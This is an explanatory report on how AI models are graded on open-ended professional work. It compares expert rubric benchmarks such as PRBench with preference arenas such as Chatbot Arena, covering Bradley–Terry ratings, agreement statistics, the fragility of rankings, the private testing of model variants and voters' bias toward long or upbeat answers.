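# Grading AI on open-ended professional work: expert rubrics compared with preference votes

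## Grading work that has no single right answer

An open-ended task has many acceptable answers and no single answer key. Legal memos and investment advice are examples, and professionals now ask AI language models for both. Two methods of grading the results dominate. In a rubric benchmark, a grader checks each answer against a list of criteria that professionals wrote for that task. In a preference arena, people see two answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and a formula (usually the Bradley–Terry model) turns the votes into a ranking of models. Both methods lead to claims that one model does professional work better than another, but they rely on different people making different kinds of judgments.

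*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 law and finance tasks collected from 182 professionals. In one, a New Hampshire lawyer asks for the best pretrial strategy for a client indicted for felony wiretapping because he or she recorded a police officer on video with sound. The officer had searched the client's house without a warrant, and the client filmed the officer on a smartphone. The officer then arrested the client in the driveway for recording without permission.

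This request has several correct answers, so an answer key with only one would not work. A lawyer could move to dismiss on free-speech grounds, or argue that an officer working in public view cannot reasonably expect that nobody is recording. The lawyer might also be able to challenge the indictment for failing to allege that the client knew the recording was illegal, or could take these arguments to the prosecutor before filing anything. A good memo will probably combine some of these approaches, in an order the writer judges best, and two excellent memos might share almost no sentences. Checking only the conclusion, that the charge will probably fail, would not help much because the lawyer needs the argument more than the prediction.

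Graders can get an answer key by changing the task. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes early legal benchmarks that did this. One posed multiple-choice questions, and others compared a model's output with fixed labels or reference answers. Such tests treat recovering a predefined answer as a proxy for quality, but lawyers are not hired to do that. Court results can't serve as the key either because, as the same paper points out, strong briefs can lose on bad facts or before an unsympathetic judge, and weak ones can win when the law clearly favours their side.

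Work with no single right answer can be graded in two ways. A grader can write down in advance what a good answer contains and then check for it. The expert's list for the wiretapping request, for instance, includes the constitutional right to record police officers in public. Or the grader can put two answers side by side and choose the better one. Akyürek and colleagues prefer the list. They argue that arena scores, which come from such comparisons, are coarse, noisy and have little expert grounding, so developers learn little from them about what a model can and cannot do. The objection to lists is that a grader using one cannot reward what its author did not think of. Yang and colleagues argue that experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force when they read it but find it hard to spell out beforehand.

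Both ideas are much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), showed how to build a scale from only "better" and "worse" judgments. An observer who sees the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always prefer the same one, so how often one wins indicates how far apart they are. In the simplest version of the law, a specimen that wins half the time is equal to the other, and one that wins 76% of the time is one unit above it, where the unit is the typical spread in how good a single specimen seems from one occasion to the next. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they turned a marker's private impression into criteria that someone else could apply in the same way. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide the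 judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric gives a score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no for each small statement about the answer. The PRBench team told its experts to write atomic statements.

### Judge, object and scale

Put a rubric benchmark beside a public arena and three things differ.

One difference is who does the judging. Arena takes votes from any member of the public who chooses to take part. In PRBench, lawyers and finance professionals contribute their expertise through the grading criteria, but they do not do most of the grading. Evaluating 20 models on 19,356 criteria, with three runs each, required about 1.16 million yes-or-no verdicts. The team gave that work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers.

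A rubric grader judges parts of an answer, one criterion at a time, while a voter gives a single verdict on the whole answer.

Rubrics also differ from votes in using an absolute scale, because the grader judges each answer alone against a fixed standard. A vote is relative. It ranks one answer above another without establishing whether either is good, so a negligent memo can win if the other memo is also negligent.

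These differences usually occur together, but they don't have to. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) treats parts versus whole and absolute versus relative as separate dimensions, and several of the combinations have been tried in school assessment.

| Way of grading | Judge | Object | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric benchmark (PRBench) | LLM judge with experts' criteria | Parts | Absolute |
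| Public preference arena | Member of the public | Whole | Relative |
| Analytic marking of exam essays | Trained examiner | Parts | Absolute |
| Impression marking of exam essays | Trained examiner | Whole | Absolute |
| Comparative judgement of exam essays | Trained examiner | Whole | Relative |
| Pupils comparing reports of an experiment | Pupil | Whole | Relative |

Graders could also use the missing combination and compare individual parts of the work. For example, a lawyer could read two memos and judge only which one states the law more accurately.

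Suppose a model ranks first in a public arena and fifth on a rubric benchmark. The public may like things in a legal memo that lawyers do not. Lawyers might also have preferred this model's memos as wholes, but the rubric's criteria missed what was good about them. Or the memos may have been about equally good, and voters who had to pick a winner relied on small differences that would barely have affected an absolute score. The two results are equally consistent with all three explanations, because the arena and the benchmark differ in who judges, whether they judge whole memos or separate criteria, and whether they compare memos or score each one alone. To find out which difference matters, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other two fixed, for example by asking lawyers to vote.

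Research on exam marking shows how easily an uncontrolled comparison misleads. Advocates of comparative judgement, a form of pairwise voting used to grade exams, had long argued that it works because people are better at comparing than at giving marks. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested this on 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16. In one earlier study, 16 examiners had compared random pairs of these essays, so that each essay received about 13 judgments. In another, 17 markers had each given every essay an ordinary mark. The comparisons predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments better than a single examiner's mark did, but this was not a fair test because they combined about 13 judgments per essay and the mark reflected only one.

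So Benton and Gallacher turned the marks into comparisons. For each pair of essays an examiner had compared in the first study, they checked which one a marker in the second study had marked higher and counted it as the winner, tossing a coin for ties. They then analyzed these pseudo-comparisons with the same kind of statistical model. With the number of judgments and the statistics equal, the advantage of real comparison disappeared, and they concluded that there is "nothing magical" about placing two essays side by side. The real comparisons had taken about as much examiner time as marking every essay three times, but predicted other results only about as well as marking it twice. The study covers one essay question in one exam, and Benton and Gallacher warn that results may differ in other subjects. Unlike the markers, the examiners who compared essays had experience with that exam paper,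 which if anything should have helped comparison.

Given this result, a comparison of rubric benchmarks with arenas should also hold constant the number of judgments behind each score and the formula that combines them.

Advocates of comparing work instead of rating it also tend to treat two claims as one. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) separate them in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*. The first claim is that humans compare better than they rate. It is usually supported by Thurstone's work, but Thurstone used specimens such as handwriting, which an observer can take in almost at a glance. Someone who compares two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second, and may end up measuring both against a private standard, which is absolute judgment. The same could happen with two legal memos. The second claim is that comparisons are valid because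 experts make them, and they object that the literature rarely defines an expert. Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in *The validity of comparative judgement* with a summary of the reliability and validity findings from a decade of their research.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated gradings of the same answer agree. Validity is how closely a score tracks the quality that its designers want to measure. Walland and Benton describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. If a second grader would have given a memo a very different score, the first score depended heavily on who happened to grade it. But graders can also agree on a score that tracks something other than the intended quality.

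Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each check one memo against the same ten criteria. The verdicts below are invented. The last column shows the verdicts a grader with unlimited time and a law library would reach.

| Criterion | Expert | LLM judge | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Met | Met | Met |
| 2 | Met | Met | Met |
| 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| 4 | Met | Met | Not met |
| 5 | Met | Met | Not met |
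| 6 | Met | Not met | Met |
| 7 | Not met | Met | Not met |
| 8 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 9 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 10 | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The two graders agree on eight criteria out of ten. That sounds good, but some of the agreement would have come about anyway. Each grader chose "met" six times. Two graders who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would both say "met" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both say "not met" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52% of the criteria without reading the memo. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders actually fill:

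kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all verdicts are the same. If the expert marks nine out of ten criteria as met, a judge who passes everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

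Macro-F1 measures how well one grader reproduces the verdicts of another, here the expert, whose verdicts serve as the reference. The LLM judge and the expert each gave six "met" verdicts, and five of them match. The judge's precision (the share of its "met" verdicts that match the expert's) and recall (the share of the expert's "met" verdicts that it reproduced) are therefore both 5/6. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum), which is 0.83. For "not met", precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 0.75. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.79. Because both kinds of verdict count equally, however rare one of them is, the lazy judge also does badly on this measure, with an F1 of 0.95 on "met", 0 on "not met", and a macro-F1 of 0.47.

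On PRBench, an LLM judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, as measured by kappa and macro-F1. When two experts graded the same answers on 101 tasks, their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.589 and a macro-F1 of 0.813. The LLM judge that Akyürek and colleagues later used averaged 0.603 and 0.801 against the two experts.

But suppose criteria 4 and 5 concern what two court decisions held. The memo describes both decisions fluently but wrongly, and neither grader looks them up, so both pass the memo on these criteria. Their shared mistakes raise kappa and macro-F1 just as shared correct verdicts would. If the LLM judge switched its verdicts on criteria 6 and 7 to match the expert's, both statistics would rise to a perfect 1, but the memo would still get credit for two misdescribed cases. Neither formula uses the table's last column, which nobody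 has in practice.

Groups of judges who compare pieces of work can each be highly consistent yet reward different qualities. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs describe an experiment by McMahon and Jones in which pupils and teachers separately compared pupils' accounts of a chemistry experiment. Reliability was 0.893 for the pupils and 0.874 for the teachers, but the pupils rewarded factual recall and the teachers rewarded scientific explanation. The reliability figures do not show this difference, so whoever uses the scores has to decide on other grounds whose idea of quality should count. Thurstone gave a related warning in 1927, that pooling a group's judgments is safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens.

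Validity is harder to check than reliability because, as Yang and colleagues put it, each grading method is itself a definition of quality, so it cannot also serve as the standard for choosing between definitions. Researchers therefore check validity indirectly. They can correlate the scores with an outside measure, as in the GCSE study, though it is hard to say what that measure would be for a legal memo. They can also produce answers that are better and worse by design and see whether a grading method puts them in the intended order, as Yang and colleagues did with practising lawyers. The weakness of this second approach is that somebody still has to decide what makes the better answers better.

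## How pairwise votes become a ranking

In April 2023, university researchers launched Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors decide what makes one answer better than another. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose votes over scores because they could not expect a large and varied crowd to apply one rubric consistently.

### A battle on Arena

The site calls each comparison a battle. Suppose the lawyer in the wiretapping case takes the request there. The lawyer types it in his or her own words, since the site has no preset prompts. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. If neither stands out, the lawyer can ask both models follow-up questions until one does. The lawyer then votes for the better answer, or clicks a different button to declare a tie or reject both answers. Only after the vote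 does the site reveal the models' names and draw a new pair.

Hiding the models' names keeps voters from favoring a model for its reputation. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast by people who already know the names do not count towards the rankings. A model can also reveal its identity by mentioning its maker, so the original team used a keyword filter to remove conversations where this happened.

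Some pairs of models are drawn more often than others. One more vote on a lopsided pair adds little information, so Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. In their simulation, estimating every pair's win rate to a given precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random draws. The difference was much smaller for the models' overall scores (16,400 votes against 17,200).

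By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on about 50 models. On 22 November 2026, the text chat leaderboard alone covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026). The project is now a company, also called Arena, and has other leaderboards for web development, search, documents, images, video and agents. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that the company's annualized revenue had reached $100 million. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its revenue comes from selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of its customers are companies whose models it ranks.

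### From votes to ratings

Raw win rates would make a poor ranking because models meet different opponents, and winning 60% of battles against weak models is easier than winning 60% against strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model deals with this by giving each model one number, its rating, and predicting every battle from the difference between two ratings. On the scale familiar from chess, the formula is:

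P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A should win 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) of the decisive votes. With a 100-point lead, that is 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. A 50-point lead gives about 57%, and a 10-point lead about 51.4%. At 400 points, the odds are ten to one.

A computer estimates the ratings by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. In an invented example with three models and 100 votes on each pair, A beats B 64 times, B beats C 64 times, and A beats C 70 times. The first two results each suggest a gap of 100 points, which would put A 200 points above C and give it 76 wins over C instead of 70. No set of ratings fits all three results exactly. The best fit puts A 83 points above B and B 83 points above C. These ratings predict 62, 62 and 72 wins, so each model's predicted total matches its actual total (134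 wins for A). The same method can estimate the gap between two models that were never compared directly, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Early versions of the leaderboard used Elo ratings, which come from chess and use the same win formula. Elo updates the two players' ratings after every game, which suits people whose strength changes. A fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so there is no reason for last week's votes to count for more than last year's. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that ratings updated one game at a time never settle on the true values. Fitting the ratings to all the votes at once solves this problem, if true values exist.

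A tie is usually counted as half a win for each side, which pulls ratings together. In Arena's detailed table for text chat, 29 points separate first place from tenth, compared with 36 points in Arena's version without ties.

### How many votes separate two models

Suppose two models really are 50 points apart, so the stronger one should win 57.1% of decisive votes. A tied pair would also drift away from 50% by luck. With n votes, the standard error of the winning share is about 0.5/√n, and a result counts as different from a tie at 95% confidence when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The votes needed are therefore:

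n = (1.96 × 0.5 / (winning share − 0.5))²

For the 50-point pair, the stronger model's margin over 50% is 0.0715, and n is 188 votes. For a 10-point pair, with one fifth of the gap, the margin is only 0.0144, and n rises to about 4,600, or about 25 times as many votes.

| Rating gap | Stronger model's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 50 |
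| 50 points | 57.1% | about 200 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 7 points | 51.0% | about 9,500 |

These figures are minimums. With exactly that many votes, the expected result is right at the threshold, so the test would miss the difference about half the time. Doubling the votes raises the chance of detecting it to about 80%. Many votes also don't pick a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on model versions that did not change and found that voters picked a winner 64% of the time. At that rate, two models 10 points apart would need about 7,200 votes in all to reach the minimum.

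The last row of the table uses a 7-point gap because that was the gap between first and second place on the text leaderboard on 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. If those ratings are right, people who have to choose between the two will pick Carbon 51 times in 100.

Few pairs get thousands of direct votes. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, so each pair averages about 100 votes, and many have none. Among the 106 unchanging models that Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied, only 40% of the possible pairs had any votes. The gap between two neighbours on the leaderboard is therefore estimated mostly from indirect evidence, through votes involving other models, and its uncertainty has to be calculated from the fit to all the votes.

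Arena reports this uncertainty as a rank spread, the best and worst rank a model could have given all the models' confidence intervals. In the detailed table, the leader's rating is 1,526 ± 10, so its true rating could be as low as 1,516. The intervals of the next two models extend above that, to 1,527 and 1,517, but the fourth model's ends at 1,513. Two models could therefore be ahead of the leader, so its rank spread is 1 to 3. The third model's spread is 1 to 8. Chiang and colleagues add that a ranking strictly needs wider intervals than a single rating does, because all the ratings have to fall inside their intervals at the same time.

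Ratings are least certain for new models. The leader in that table had 4,273 votes, while the model in sixth place had 84,375. In a 2025 study, University of Michigan researchers compared several rating systems and found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, so a new model could look stronger than it was. They preferred Glicko, a system used in e-sports. LMArena, as the company was then called, later added a reweighting step for models with fewer battles to its published code.

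### What the formula assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each AI model has a single strength, whatever the request. Chiang and colleagues' own data show that this is only a rough approximation. They had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on recommending films, which correspond to rating gaps of about 585 and 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. A single overall gap averages across whatever people happened to ask, so it is of little use to a lawyer who never asks about films or Python.

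Giving each model a single rating also assumes that voters' preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose voters prefer A's memos to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's, each by 60 votes to 40. This could happen if A cites more cases than B, B is clearer than C, and C is more practical than A. No set of ratings can match these votes, because A's rating would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The best fit gives all three models the same rating and predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, when the actual split is 60–40.

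For professional work, the most important assumption is that votes from all voters can be pooled. In a hypothetical example, voters cast 1,000 decisive votes between two models, and a quarter of those votes come from lawyers.

| Voters | Votes for A | Votes for B | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers (250) | 200 | 50 | A ahead by 241 |
| Everyone else (750) | 270 | 480 | B ahead by 100 |
| Pooled (1,000) | 470 | 530 | B ahead by 21 |

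The leaderboard would show a near-tie, with B ahead by 21 points, even though neither group thinks the models are close and the lawyers strongly prefer A. More votes from the same mix of people would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. If lawyers cast 40% of the votes instead of 25%, A would lead by 25 points, even if nobody changed their mind.

Arena publishes separate ratings for fields of work, including a software and IT services category with about 3.1 million votes (Arena, 2026). This helps with the first assumption but much less with the third, because Arena categorizes requests rather than voters, and anyone can ask a legal question and vote on the answers.

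To compare crowd votes with expert judgment, Chiang and colleagues had two Berkeley graduate students relabel a sample of battles, blind and with a search engine to check facts. The crowd agreed with each of these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. The team attributes most of the gap to ordinary voters overlooking factual errors. These results are reassuring for everyday chat, but with graduate students as the experts, they provide little evidence on whether the public can spot a misread statute.

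Even a correctly fitted ranking can only be as good as the votes and sampling behind it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that Arena's votes and sampling have favoured some companies.

### AlpacaEval and the single reference model

Collecting thousands of human votes takes too long for a developer who wants to test a model the same day. AlpacaEval, which a group at Stanford released in 2023, replaced the visitors with an LLM judge and their prompts with a fixed set of 805 instructions. The judge compared each of a model's answers with a reference model's answer to the same instruction. The model's score was its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it won. The first reference model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The second version used GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge.

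When every model is compared with the same reference, scoring needs no Bradley–Terry fit, and the score is easy to interpret because 50% means level with the reference. The drawback is that voters never compare two models directly, so ranking the models against each other relies on the assumption that rules out cycles.

The judge also liked long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had GPT-4 Turbo answer the instructions once with a request to be concise and once with a request to be verbose. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy was a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things:

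log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the difference in strength between the model and the reference. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers but levels off, so a huge difference counts for only a little more than a large one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for a given model. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted regression and averaging the predictions over all the instructions gives an estimate of what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

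Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference but writes longer answers, and this adds 0.46 to its log-odds. Its raw win rate is 61%, but setting the length term to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 50%. In the experiment with concise and verbose answers, the correction narrowed the range of win rates to 41.9%–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. However, the correction removes some legitimate credit, since a longer memo is sometimes better because it covers more of the law. Arena later added a similar adjustment, called style control, to its own ratings.

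AlpacaEval is now mostly of historical interest because its instructions, largely short, everyday requests, became too easy to separate strong models. Its LLM-judged successors use harder prompts. Arena-Hard-Auto, which members of the Arena team released in 2024, has 500 prompts selected from those Arena's users submitted. For professional work, the replacements are rubric benchmarks such as PRBench and expert comparisons such as GDPval, in which professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's.

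### Preferred does not mean acceptable

Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. A rating of 1,527 therefore has meaning only relative to other models' ratings. If every model on the site began inventing court cases at the same rate, and voters' choices between the models stayed the same, no rating would change.

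The gap between two models' ratings measures how often people prefer one to the other, which is not quite the same as how much better its answers are. A model can win 64% of votes because it is far better on some requests and worse on others, or because most voters notice a small, steady advantage in layout.

Arena voters can say that neither answer is good enough by choosing "both are bad", but the ratings don't preserve that information. Bradley–Terry works with wins and losses, so a "both are bad" vote can only be counted as a tie or left out. The leaderboard code that the Arena team first published counted it as a tie. Counting it this way gives two memos that would each lose the client's case the same effect on the ratings as two equally excellent ones.

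Chen, Zheng and Zhu found from the voting records that "both are bad" made up 17% of the votes on their unchanging models between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Over the 2024 part of the data it rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The rise was almost as steep after the researchers controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts, which suggests that harder questions explain little of it. It also appeared when they followed the same voters over time. They conclude that voters raised their standards as better models came out. The public records don't include the prompts themselves, so the controls rely on labels and could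 have missed some of the change in what people asked.

Over the same period, the average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose by 245 points, but the share of all votes that rejected both answers changed little, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A law firm deciding whether to let a model draft memos needs to know how many of them a partner could sign. Ratings don't measure this, because they only compare models with one another. One model could lead another by 100 points whether both write memos fit to sign 19 times in 20 or only once in 20.

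## What distorts a preference ranking

Akyürek and colleagues call arena scores coarse, noisy, subjective and lacking in expert grounding. Their criticism covers Chatbot Arena, AlpacaEval and two newer leaderboards, Arena Expert and Showdown. Their own employer, Scale AI, runs Showdown. They offer little evidence, but other researchers have tested much of the criticism.

Preference votes are coarse because they record which memo won but not why. A developer whose model loses 60% of its legal comparisons can't tell from the votes whether to work on its research or its tone. The ranks can be coarse too. When Showdown launched in September 2025, four of its 13 models shared third place, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

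The other complaints are about different problems that need different remedies. For example, collecting more votes reduces noise but doesn't correct for a preference for long answers that most voters share.

### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a quick way to estimate how few votes someone could delete to change which model comes first. Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much removing each vote would change the gap between two closely ranked models' ratings. It then deletes the votes with the largest effect, refits the Bradley–Terry model to the rest, and checks whether the order has flipped. Because the refit is exact, every flip it reports is real, but it can miss flips that a full search would find.

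On a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting two was enough. GPT-4-1106-preview moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. In both deleted votes it had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five. The team ran the same test on other arenas and on two sports:

| Data | Judge | Deletions that change first place | Share of data |
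|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena (web development) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | None | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
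| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The Chatbot Arena result is less serious than it sounds. Suppose a model has 5,000 decisive battles, with about a 70% chance of winning each. The 95% confidence interval for its rating is then roughly ±10 points. Deleting two losses in battles that it had a 90% chance of winning would raise its rating by about 0.3 points. A lead that small is well within the confidence interval, so the models were already effectively tied. Basketball supports this interpretation, because its ranking is also easy to flip even though it has no careless voters.

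Ranks that take confidence intervals into account can flip too. In some arenas, a small deletion of votes was enough that a model was no longer the sole leader. Any ranking rule with a cutoff has this weakness when a model is right at the cutoff.

MT-bench is more robust than the other AI rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is due to its 80 carefully designed questions and its expert annotators. The questions may well help, but the table gives less support to the role of the experts, because MT-bench was also far more robust than the arenas when an LLM judge did the voting. It also covers only six models, so the top two may be further apart in rating, and the team found that rankings are easier to flip when ratings are close.

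It is therefore fair to call the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard noisy, but much less fair to call a 100-point difference between models noisy.

### The best of 27 tries

Even many honest votes can produce a misleading ranking if companies choose which results the public sees. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported that some companies had done this on Arena, where a company could test many variants of a model, see their ratings in private and publish only the best. The researchers, several of them at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, analysed records of about two million battles. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 unreleased Meta models and 10 from Google on the site under anonymous names. They found none from academic labs.

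Choosing the highest-rated of several variants inflates ratings because every rating is partly luck. If a company entered 27 identical copies of one model, and each got 1,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of each rating would be about 11 points. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings would be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. That is about three quarters of the gap between first and tenth place in Arena's detailed table.

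The researchers tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidate versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. Arena was more convincing about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a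 gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The rough method used above for the 27 copies gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

Arena also argued that the gain fades as new votes arrive, which is true of the part that comes from luck. If the luckiest of the 27 copies collects 9,000 more votes after its release, its 22 extra points shrink to about 2. But real variants differ, so the company also learns which one Arena's visitors like best, and new votes don't remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help people find the best model. This helps a law firm only if the firm and Arena's visitors like the same things in an answer.

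Testing also gives companies data, because they receive the prompts people send to their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the open-weight ones brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

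To test how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a model on equal-sized mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto, whose prompts come from Arena's users, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena replied that an LLM judge grades the benchmark, so the experiment does not measure any gain in human votes. The objection is fair, but the experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at the kind of request Arena's users make without improving much at other tasks.

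The paper also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirements weaken the indirect comparisons that the ranking relies on, because fewer battles connect old models to new ones.

The NeurIPS 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept the main claims but left out the companies' names. By then, LMArena had begun to change the leaderboard's rules. At first, it marked a score as "provisional" only if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and removed the mark after 2,000 new votes. Under the rules of 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, any model that was on the site anonymously before its release has a preliminary score until enough new votes come in. Arena also lists retired models publicly, and nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it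 has begun. Arena reweights the votes so that showing some models more often than others does not bias the ratings.

The researchers' two main requests were that Arena publish every private result and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. The 2026 rules include neither change. Companies may still test several unreleased variants, withdraw any of them and keep the results private. Reweighting can't fix this, because it corrects for how often models appear, not for which results stay hidden.

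### Llama 4

Meta's 27 variants came before the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. In an announcement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on the leaderboard. This was not the version that people could download. Within days, LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the battles for people to inspect, promised stricter rules and added the downloadable version to the site. According to Willison, Mark Zuckerberg later said on a podcast that the released version had no such tuning, "so it's further down".

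Under Arena's current rules, a company that wants an early score for an upcoming model must confirm in writing that the version it submits is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. But a company can still tune a model to please voters and then release that same model.

### Length, formatting and tone

Arena's own researchers have measured some of what pleases voters. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry regression: length, and the number of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression then has this form:

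log-odds that A wins = A's strength − B's strength + (length effect × length difference) + (formatting effects × formatting differences)

The length difference is the gap between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of those lengths. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

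The regression can separate style from strength because a model's answers vary in style from battle to battle. If A beats B more often in the battles where A writes more, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. As with AlpacaEval's length correction, the result estimates how the models would compare if their answers were alike in style.

Length mattered far more than formatting. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and on difficult prompts it tied for first place.

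Arena later added emojis and tone to the style features it adjusts for, using an LLM to label each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. This is a problem when using the votes to judge professional work such as legal memos, which are supposed to sound neutral.

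Voters on Scale AI's platform also prefer long answers. Scale AI found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Voters also preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they assumed a slower model was thinking harder.

Preferences about style can be justified. A client who has to read a memo late at night may be right to prefer the one with clear headings. But style control does not separate justified preferences from unjustified ones. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model's answer both longer and better. To find out how much length matters by itself, researchers would have to vary it in an experiment, which Li and colleagues say they hope to do.

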